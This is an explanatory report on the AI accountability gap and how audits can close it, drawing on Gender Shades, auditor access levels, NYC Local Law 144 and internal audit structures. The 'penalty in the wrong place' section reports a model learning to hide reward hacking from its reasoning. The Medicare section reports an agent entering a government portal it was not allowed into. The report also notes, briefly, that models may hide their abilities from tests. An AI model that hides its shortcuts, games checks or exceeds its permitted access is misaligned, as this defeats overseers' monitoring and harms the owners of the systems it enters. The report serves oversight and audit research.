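# Accountability Gaps in Large-Scale AI Development and Process-Based Assurance

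## What the accountability gap is

The accountability gap in artificial intelligence (AI) arises when a system causes harm that its makers could not foresee, that nobody can trace to a decision, and that nobody answers for. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), a team of nine with eight members at Google, wrote that people who build AI systems struggle to identify harmful effects before release, and that once a system is in use, a problem can become "difficult or impossible to trace back" to its source. They proposed a five-stage audit that a company's own employees carry out during development.

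The accountability gap comes from several separate failures. Developers miss harms partly because they test for reliability instead. A power station can run for years without a fault while polluting its surroundings. Raji and colleagues argue that an AI system can similarly pass every engineering check on reliability and still break its developer's promises about fairness or safety. Outside investigators look for such failures, but mostly after release, when people have already been harmed.

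Missing records are also part of the accountability gap. Aerospace engineers link each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it, a practice called traceability. US law requires medical device makers to keep their design process auditable, and they keep the evidence in a "design history file". AI developers had no similar practice in 2020. Raji and colleagues found that the origin of a large dataset is often hard to establish, that a model's weights (the numbers set during training) are hard to relate to any requirement, and that documents are scattered across teams or do not exist.

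Some AI principles also come without a procedure for testing them. When Raji and colleagues wrote, at least 63 initiatives had published statements of AI principles, but the industry had no proven method for putting them into practice. For example, a promise to avoid "unfair bias" does not specify how much error rates may differ between two groups before the company holds back a release, so engineers cannot test whether a system meets it. Some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have since become more specific about certain dangers. Their published safety frameworks set out what they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level.

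A developer can fix one of these failures and still have the others. For example, if a decision was fully logged but never tested against any standard, an investigator can tell who made it but not whether it was wrong.

### Who answers, and to whom

Raji and colleagues define accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts, but they do not specify who may demand the answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of the European Union, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a superior or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

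Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a penalty, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal or come from the forum itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Similarly, an audit team inside an AI company can do its work without the power to stop a launch, provided it reports to somebody who has that power.

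Transparency alone does not meet the definition of accountability. A developer that publishes a long document about its model has informed the public, but no reader can require it to explain further.

Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective. An audit before release mostly fits this view, because by the time an auditor asks why a team chose a dataset, the team has already made the choice. Bovens adds that people who expect questions adjust their conduct in advance. Accountability for an AI system, then, means being answerable for the system, its behaviour and its effects to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences.

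### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revises these barriers for machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

"Many hands" is the difficulty of finding who is to blame for harm when many people contributed to it. In 1996 the contributors already included separate groups of engineers within a company where no single person made every decision, the makers of other software the system depended on, and the makers of the hardware. Machine learning adds a pipeline in which some people frame the task and choose the data, others choose a type of model, others run training many times and pick the "best" result by some measure,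 and others monitor the model in use. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained, which adds the people in that company's pipeline. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless call tracing such harm "an addressable technical challenge", and the case for auditing during development depends on their being right.

Programmers have long spoken of bugs as inevitable and nobody's fault. The excuse is stronger in machine learning, because a statistical model will make some errors however carefully people build it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate. When it misses a tumour, the developer can say that some misses were inevitable. If accuracy later falls well below 94 per cent, the developer can call that a bug and avoid the question of whether someone was negligent.

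People can also avoid accountability by blaming the computer, which makes an error rate that someone decided to accept look like a property of the machine. They can blame randomness in a similar way. Changing only the order of a tumour-detection model's training examples can change how well it performs, so a developer may attribute a missed tumour to chance, even though somebody chose which trained version to release.

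The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for them in the terms of use. Cooper and colleagues add that vendors of machine-learning systems have cited trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, and that companies have shifted blame onto users, as happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot.

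Tracing decisions matters even when a company can be held liable as a whole, because a company that has paid may still not know which decision to change before the next release, and victims may still not know what happened to them. A court can treat the company as a single actor, which Bovens calls corporate accountability, without searching for the individuals responsible. For some harms, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a company pays without proof that it did anything wrong. Both approaches compensate victims, and strict liability gives the company a strong reason to take care.

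### The philosophers' responsibility gap

Philosophers use a similar name for a different problem. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual normally passes control from manufacturer to operator because it describes what the machine will do. This transfer fails when a machine goes on learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own parameters in use, so on Matthias's argument nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

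Better records would not help in that case, because an investigator could know the lift's whole history and still find nobody at fault. The accountability gap is more ordinary. Somebody chose the data and somebody waived a test, but no one can now say who or why, or no one has the standing to ask.

The two problems arise together when a developer says in its defence that its system was unpredictable. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This matters for AI companies because releasing a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict is itself a decision, and an auditor can ask what the person who approved it knew at the time. The forum in Bovens's definition can also demand reasons without first settling who is to blame.

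### Why size widens the gap

Wide use exposes failures that testing misses. A fault that occurs at random once in a million uses has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 cases, but about a 63 per cent chance of appearing on any given day in a product used a million times a day (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63).

Large organisations also divide decisions among people who do not see each other's work. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Raji and colleagues note that each decision may be correct in its own narrow context while the combination fails. Staff turnover makes this worse. Bovens describes public bodies whose conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because the people who set a rule have often left before anyone sees how it works. AI teams move faster than most public bodies and build in short, repeated cycles, whereas aerospace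 and medical-device makers rely more on planned phases with a document at each step. AI teams often do not write down their requirements, so an investigator has nothing to compare a bad output with.

Changing one part of a machine learning system can change how the other parts behave. *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* calls this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model computes a score from several inputs, each with its own weight. If the typical values of one input shift, the weights on all the others may change when the team retrains the model. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. In a lending model, for instance, postcode and income carry overlapping information, so if a team drops postcode, training may put more weight on income. An investigator therefore cannot find a fault by swapping one part at a time,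 and a test done before retraining is weak evidence about how the model behaves afterwards.

Much of this can happen before the public sees the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them, and that governance of such use appears to be absent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes several ways internal use differs from public use. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Some employees can rewrite the instructions that steer the model, and the model may be able to change code or launch training runs. Developers tend to change the system continuously because they have no customers who want a stable version, and no release date requires them to stop and test it. Outside users and journalists cannot notice faults because they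 have no access to the system.

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI address internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that the laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. AI tools also add to the problem of many hands. Kwon and Casper report that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. The person named beside a change in the log may therefore have only approved it, not written it.

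### One harm, traced backwards

Suppose a chat assistant tells a parent, in Tagalog, to give a small child twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and the child ends up in hospital. The company's investigator starts from the assistant's release and works backward.

The sign-off is easy to find. A vice-president approved the launch based on a line that read "medical safety: pass". The line links to a dashboard that now shows results for a newer model.

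The testing team says its medical test had 2,000 questions, all in English. The requirement was for "safe medical advice" and did not specify languages. The team recalls running the test about three weeks before launch, but the log does not include the model version.

During those three weeks, a training team had changed the mix of training examples to stop the assistant refusing harmless questions. Complaints fell, but nobody repeated the medical test because nobody thought the change had anything to do with medicine.

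Earlier, during data preparation, a filter for duplicate web pages had removed most of the Tagalog health leaflets. The log gives the date, the new threshold and the comment "clean-up". The engineer who chose the threshold has left the company.

The company has no record that links the test result to the model customers received or gives the reason for the filter. It could retrain the model without one of the changes to see which caused the harm, but that is expensive, and the retrained model would differ in other ways too. Everyone involved can truthfully say that they did their own job, but the company has no explanation to give if the parent demands one.

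### The vocabulary of audit

An auditor would describe what was missing in a handful of terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the dosage case |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An independent check of a system, process or organisation against stated criteria | Someone outside the product team compares the release with the company's rules |
| Audit criteria | The principles, policies, standards or laws against which an audit judges what it finds | No dose above the published limit, in any language the product supports |
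| Control | A rule, check or technical measure that should prevent or detect a failure | Any change to the training mix triggers a repeat of the medical test |
| Artifact | A document that people produce or collect during an audit | The test log, with the exact model version |
| Assurance | An evidence-backed statement, to someone who relies on it, that a claim holds | A report to the board that the repeat test followed all nine changes that quarter |

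The terms "verification" and "evaluation" are easily confused. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power used in training. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, a laboratory that counts a model's dangerous answers is carrying out an evaluation, and the count can serve as evidence in an audit once someone compares it with a criterion.

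Auditors also separate evidence about a product from evidence about a process. Product evidence comes from the system's behaviour, such as how many bad answers it gives to 2,000 questions. Process evidence concerns how people built, tested and approved the system. In the dosage case, the product evidence looked good, but a check of the process would have revealed the missing languages and the test that nobody repeated. Sometimes a team follows every rule and still ships a bad model because the rules didn't cover something. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part in isolation an "abstraction error", and an auditor can make this mistake with paperwork as easily as with test scores.

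"Process-based assurance" means assurance based on evidence of how people built, tested and approved a system, as well as how it behaves. The phrase describes the approach, which Raji and colleagues themselves call end-to-end internal auditing.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". In corporate governance, it is a permanent unit that checks whether a company's risk management works. The unit is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors. In the looser sense, an internal audit is any audit by members of the audited organisation, as opposed to an external audit by outsiders. Schuett places the 2020 paper in this looser group. Some writers also count outside testers as internal if they have a contract with the company.

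Raji and colleagues propose an embedded audit, which takes place inside the developer during development, with access to people, records and unfinished models. A company could give that work to an internal audit function in the strict sense, or to an ethics team that answers to the head of product. Either might call its work an internal audit, but only the internal audit function by definition has a direct line to the board.

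## What outsiders can and cannot check

Part of the case for auditing inside a company is that outsiders can see too little. Raji and colleagues argue that external audits are "fundamentally limited" because outsiders cannot see how a company works internally, and that external auditors can access only a model's outputs. They concede that the company's interests affect outside experts less. The best test of the claim is the most successful external audit of an AI product to date, in which the auditors had no more access than a paying customer.

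### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products sold in 2017 that classified a face in a photograph as male or female. They were made by Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. None of the companies reported in their documentation how well their products did on standard tests.

The standard tests would not have helped much, because 80 and 86 per cent of the people in two widely used collections of photographs had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations with skin colours towards opposite ends of the human range. A dermatologist determined the skin type of each face on a six-point scale, which the researchers then divided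 into "lighter" and "darker".

The products' overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 per cent, and a company could have presented such a product as ready for the market. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the photographs but at least 61 per cent of each product's mistakes.

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

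| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Megvii | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | no test | no test | no test | no test | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Kairos | no test | no test | no test | no test | 22.5 | 0.0 |

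All three named companies improved most on the group for which they had done worst. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos performed about as well as the named companies had a year earlier, which suggests that being named made a difference. The comparison is weak on its own, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit probably prompted the fixes or at least hastened them.

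The follow-up also gives a good reason not to leave testing to the company. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0 per cent. IBM had counted only the faces for which its software reported at least 99 per cent confidence. Neither figure is false, but a customer who uses every answer the software gives will see an error rate closer to 17.0 per cent.

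The cause of the errors was harder to find. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments were one possible explanation, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the members' skin types varied widely. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 24 per cent of darker-skinned women, so photo quality could not explain the whole gap. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few faces like those the products misclassified, but the companies' documentation did not describe that data. IBM and Microsoft later spoke publicly about the importance of better data, but outsiders still could not tell how much of the improvement came from new photographs and how much from changes to the training method.

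Two outsiders found a serious failure, measured it and probably got it reduced. They could not find out who had chosen the training photographs, or whether anyone at the three companies had known about the errors before selling the product.

### What each kind of access allows

What outsiders can check depends on the access the company gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into several kinds and lists which tests each one permits.

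| Access | What the auditor can use | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the resulting outputs | Test questions, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour by hand or by automated search |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | More efficient searches for inputs that cause failures |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and internal calculations | Much stronger searches for failures, study of how the model produces an answer, and further training to bring out hidden abilities |
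| De facto white-box | The same tests, run on the company's servers, with no way to copy the model | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests | Tracing a problem to a dataset or to a decision about method |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum an informative audit needs, because it produces concrete evidence about the system being audited. The results reflect how the system would behave in practice, whereas a document may describe it wrongly. An auditor can also test cases that have not come up yet, repeat them cheaply, and use the same method on any type of model.

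Black-box testing cannot show that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor asks a chat assistant 2,000 medical questions, drawn at random from what real users ask, and gets no dangerous answers. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, since at that rate there is about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 2,000 answers (0.9985^2,000 ≈ 0.05). If users ask a million such questions a day, that rate would mean 1,500 dangerous answers daily. Outside auditors are in a worse position than this example assumes, because the company holds the logs of what users ask and they have to guess at a representative sample.

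Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. An outsider also cannot separate the model from the filters a company puts around it. If a chat assistant refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate program that blocks certain words, and the two can fail in different circumstances. Asking the model why it refused is not a reliable way to find out, because the explanations language models give often do not match how they reached their answers.

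White-box access provides different evidence from black-box access. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish users who have mentioned being conservative from those who have mentioned being liberal. If they don't, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently, which is better evidence than any number of conversations without pandering. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

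Further training, or fine-tuning, can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Researchers have undone much of the safety training in large language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. This is a risk for any model that customers can fine-tune or that thieves might steal, and a black-box test of the finished product provides little evidence of it.

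For accountability, the most important feature of this scheme is that it treats outside-the-box access as separate from access to the model, not as a higher level of it. An auditor can have a complete copy of a model without knowing what data went into it, which tests the developer ran or who approved the release, or can read all the records without having any access to the model. In the dosage case, anyone who tested the assistant in Tagalog could have found the dangerous advice. Full access to the weights might have helped explain why the model was weak in that language. But an auditor could have traced the problem to the filter that removed the Tagalog health leaflets only through the data-preparation log.

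Contextual records also help an auditor decide where to test. An auditor who learns that the people who rated a model's answers came from a narrow group can look for biases that group might pass on. With reports of internal tests, the auditor can avoid repeating those tests and see how the developer responded to bad results.

### Late arrival and borrowed access

Outsiders usually test a system after its release. The products in Gender Shades were already on sale when Buolamwini and Gebru started, and a customer in early 2018 could still have been using a version that misclassified one in three darker-skinned women. Late testing also makes some problems harder to fix. A company can fairly easily choose different training data before it trains a model, but afterwards it must retrain the model and may have to persuade customers to switch.

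This limit has weakened somewhat for the largest models. Several developers have let selected outsiders test systems before release, though only at the company's invitation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that, as far as was publicly known, external audits of the most advanced models had involved only black-box access and limited documentation.

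Uninvited auditors depend on the company too. They may break its terms of service by using a product in ways it did not advertise, and in the United States they may risk a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. A company can also withdraw the product. IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020 and shut down the service that the Gender Shades researchers had tested, so nobody can repeat that part of the audit. Ending customers' exposure to the software was good, but an investigator examining an old decision would have nothing to test.

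Outsiders cannot check systems that a company uses only internally at all, and they may not know that these systems exist. Two incidents from 2026 involved such systems, and they give some idea of what outside auditors would have needed to find the fault.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. Developers read this text partly to catch "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

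*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model trained this way can lower its penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by still taking it but no longer mentioning it.

The model in this run mostly learned to stop mentioning its hacking. According to a passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so by the end someone who relied on the written reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed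 more than a third of them.

Output testing could have exposed this symptom to an outsider who had the model's reasoning text and an earlier version of the model for comparison. An auditor with versions from the start and end of the training run might have noticed more shortcuts in the solutions. An auditor who also read the reasoning, but only counted admissions of hacking, would have concluded that the model had improved. Comparing the reasoning with the solutions would have revealed that silent shortcuts were becoming more common.

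Outside testing could not have shown why the model mentioned hacking less often. A change in the mix of training tasks, or a general tendency towards shorter reasoning, might produce a similar pattern. Staff at Google could look up what the penalty covered and compare the run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that second run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from a comparison of small runs. Even an auditor with the model's weights would have lacked this evidence, because the penalty's settings are in the training code and the weights reflect only its effects.

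No outsider could have found the error in any case, because the run was not part of any production model and there was no product to test. The public knows about the error because Google chose to publish it, which is to the company's credit. Outsiders who read the report still cannot know how many similar errors Google has found and not published, or has failed to find.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia entered non-public parts of a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The model was working as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's statement that the agent had opened both public and non-public files.

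The harm appears to have been small. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and both sides said they had no evidence that it reached anyone's personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, and investigators were still examining it in late September.

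OpenAI's delay in reporting the access caused more anger than the access itself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, gives the timeline. The model entered the systems on 18 June. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency opened the email the next day, told Australia's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

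These dates show three delays. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover what its model had done, then roughly another four weeks to tell the government. OpenAI says that it wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government was responsible for the third delay, the twelve days between the email and the agency's first questions.

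An external audit of the model's outputs would have been little use here. Testing whether the model tends to break into websites during research tasks might have given a warning, but asking it new questions in August could not show what it did on 18 June. That required the logs of the original run, which OpenAI had. Services Australia owned the server and presumably had records of the visit, but it learned of the breach from OpenAI's email.

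The incident only partly supports relying on insiders. OpenAI's staff had the logs from the first day but went through them only after something else had gone wrong. Their access allowed them to find the breach, but nobody was responsible for looking for it promptly. Once OpenAI knew, it could decide when to tell the people affected, even though its own reputation was at stake.

### When the law requires an audit

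A law that requires outside audits might help where companies can otherwise refuse them. New York City has tried this for hiring. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

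The audit is a short calculation. The auditor works out the share of candidates that the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the share for the most successful group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

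Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may consider its software out of scope, or may be ignoring the law. A job applicant who looks at the website cannot tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

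Even a regulator with legal powers may miss violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Local Law 144 required audits but left employers to decide whether the requirement applied to them, and its regulator did not check those decisions closely. Even competent auditors could not examine employers that did not hire them, and when no audit was published, the public could not tell whether the employer was exempt or evading the law. One city's law on hiring software is weak evidence about how a better-designed law for frontier developers would work, but it does show that a right to an audit needs a clear rule about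 who is covered, a standard that the results must meet, and an authority that looks for missing reports.

### Which limits could be lifted

Companies impose many of the limits on what outsiders can check. Raji and colleagues were right in 2020 that external auditors could reach only outputs, but being an outsider doesn't require that restriction. Financial auditors, who are also outsiders, read confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules that punish leaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

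Casper and colleagues describe how AI companies could do something similar. Auditors could run white-box tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the model, or could work in a secure room at the company's offices. Non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could cover the remaining risk. They also point out that developers routinely recruit researchers from one another, so a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to carry its know-how to a competitor. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built a remote system that is secure, flexible and comprehensive. Still, a developer that cites secrecy as a reason to allow only black-box access has to explain why these arrangements would not work. Lawmakers and researchers have begun to propose deeper access for external auditors, and some laws now take steps toward it.

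Employees and outsiders also have different motives. An employee who reports a serious fault may delay a product, annoy a manager or reduce the value of their own shares, and an internal audit has to withstand that pressure. Buolamwini and Gebru had no reason to count only the faces on which IBM's software was confident. Once they had published the companies' names, the companies could not quietly set the result aside. External auditors have conflicts of interest too when the company pays them or can withdraw their access, but an outsider who needs neither the company's money nor its permission can publish an unwelcome finding more freely than almost anyone inside.

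Even if a company gave an honest outsider every record it had, the outsider could not check facts that nobody recorded. In the dosage case, the engineer could have written down the reason for the filter on the day of the change, and the testing team could have logged the model version when it ran the medical test. Gaining access a year later would not recover either fact. Timing also matters for experiments. Google could compare its faulty training run with a similar one because its staff had both runs and the means to analyse them.

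Outside oversight is insufficient on its own in the fairly narrow sense that someone has to make and keep evidence during development, and a later external test cannot replace that work. A clean external test of a product is therefore weak evidence about the process that produced it.

None of this means that internal audit is enough, or that a company with a good internal audit may turn outsiders away. OpenAI had the relevant logs for eight weeks before it found the breach, and IBM's own test produced a much more favorable figure than the outsiders' test did. The people who judge the evidence also need not be employees. An outside team working on site, with access to training logs and the right to question engineers, could do much of what Raji and colleagues want from an internal one. Such a team needs to be present while people are still making the decisions, and to report to someone who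 can change them.

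## Setting up the audit: who does it, with what access, and who hears the result

Large companies in other industries already have a standard way to place auditors within the organization. Most listed companies, and banks especially, use the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association. The model divides responsibility for risk among three groups of employees, so that teams don't repeat each other's checks or miss a risk because each assumed another was watching it.

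The first line is the teams that build and run the product. Their decisions create the risk, and they remain responsible for managing it. The second line advises those teams, monitors them and challenges their decisions. It includes risk officers and compliance staff, and at an AI company it would normally include a team that tests other teams' models for dangerous abilities. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in either kind of work. It checks whether the other two lines are doing their jobs and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

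In the dosage case, the team that changed the training mix belonged to the first line and the medical testers to the second. The testers' job was to find dangerous advice, and an internal auditor would have checked whether the testers' procedure could find it.

### The board's information problem

Boards need a third line because they depend on the people they oversee for information. Directors are legally responsible for how a company manages risk and can dismiss its senior executives, but many directors work part-time and learn about the company from those same executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Schuett describes this as a principal–agent problem.

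In a company with an internal audit function, the chief risk officer tells the board how large each risk is and what the company is doing about it, and the head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, tells the board how far it can trust that account. Suppose the risk officer rates the danger that a new model will help with cyberattacks as low because the model failed most of the test tasks. The auditor finds that the testers gave the model one attempt at each task and no software tools, although customers will be able to give it tools and as many attempts as they like. The auditor does not need to produce a rival rating and can simply tell the board that the test could easily have missed the ability.

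Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary example. In 2023, some of its board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. The board members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett concedes that it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed.

### What auditors could add, and what they would cost

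Besides informing the board, internal auditors could identify ineffective risk management. Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's own tests might be misleading. The developer may not have tested for a particular ability, or laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The testers are often the people who built the model and want to release it. Most tests record only a model's behavior, which would be unreliable evidence if the model learned to hide its abilities. Auditors could examine how the developer chooses its tests, compare them with other developers' tests, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results.

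They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all promised in their frameworks to pause if safety measures were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people who decide whether the measures are adequate have a strong incentive to conclude that they are.

Schuett suggests that the internal audit function could also receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a research lead is about to release a dangerous model may not trust management, and may not want to give sensitive details to a journalist. Internal auditors are independent of management but still inside the company. Schuett acknowledges that receiving such reports is not a typical role for them.

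These arguments concern what internal audit could do, since Schuett found no frontier developer that appeared to have one. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for AI developers, partly because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and partly because financial auditors have settled standards to apply.

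The main drawback is that audits can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4. If auditors had found a serious flaw in the methods, the board might have ordered staff to repeat the assessment, which could have taken weeks or months more. Schuett argues that such delays can benefit the company too, and points out that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, because an audit of risk management would probably not have caught a few wrong answers in a demo.

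Internal audit also depends on the auditors' skill, and few people know both AI and auditing. A developer can train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and Schuett recommends doing some of each. Even a capable team may come under informal pressure from senior managers.

### Models, systems and governance

Schuett left open how a developer should organise the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through the choices, starting with what the auditors should examine.

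| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are accurate, and whether filters block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
| System | Protection of the model's weights, access controls, logging, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, how concerns reach the board, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Slowest | Low | Low |

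Findings about models go stale fastest because both the models and the attacks on them keep changing. An auditor may confirm in January that a filter blocks every known trick for extracting dangerous instructions, but by March users may have found a new one, or the developer may have replaced the model. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days, so a three-month audit could end just before the model is taken off the market. By contrast, a logging system mostly stays the same until an engineer deliberately changes it, and companies seldom change their rules on who approves a release.

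The durable findings are less direct, however. An audit of monitoring can establish whether staff would notice an attempt to get round the safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed. An audit of governance can go well while the technical controls fail. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but attackers still got in through a vulnerability that the company knew about and had not patched. An audit of the model alone has the opposite weakness, because even perfect filters wouldn't stop a thief from copying the weights. Gomez and colleagues therefore see most value in combining the levels, although this costs the most.

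### Employees, contractors or both

An in-house team learns how the company works and can follow a problem until someone fixes it. It also uses the company's existing secure systems, so confidential information doesn't need to leave the company. But outsiders may distrust a company that audits itself, and reasonably so if the auditors come from the safety teams, since they may be checking controls they helped design. Banking supervisors recommend a cooling-off period before someone who moves into auditing audits former colleagues.

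A company can instead hire an outside firm to do all the audit work. The firm already has tested methods and can start quickly. Monzo, a British bank, began this way and moved to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024. The drawbacks are greater for a frontier developer than for a bank, because the firm needs access to material that could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, and it may know little about how the company trains its models. It may also hope to sell the company other services.

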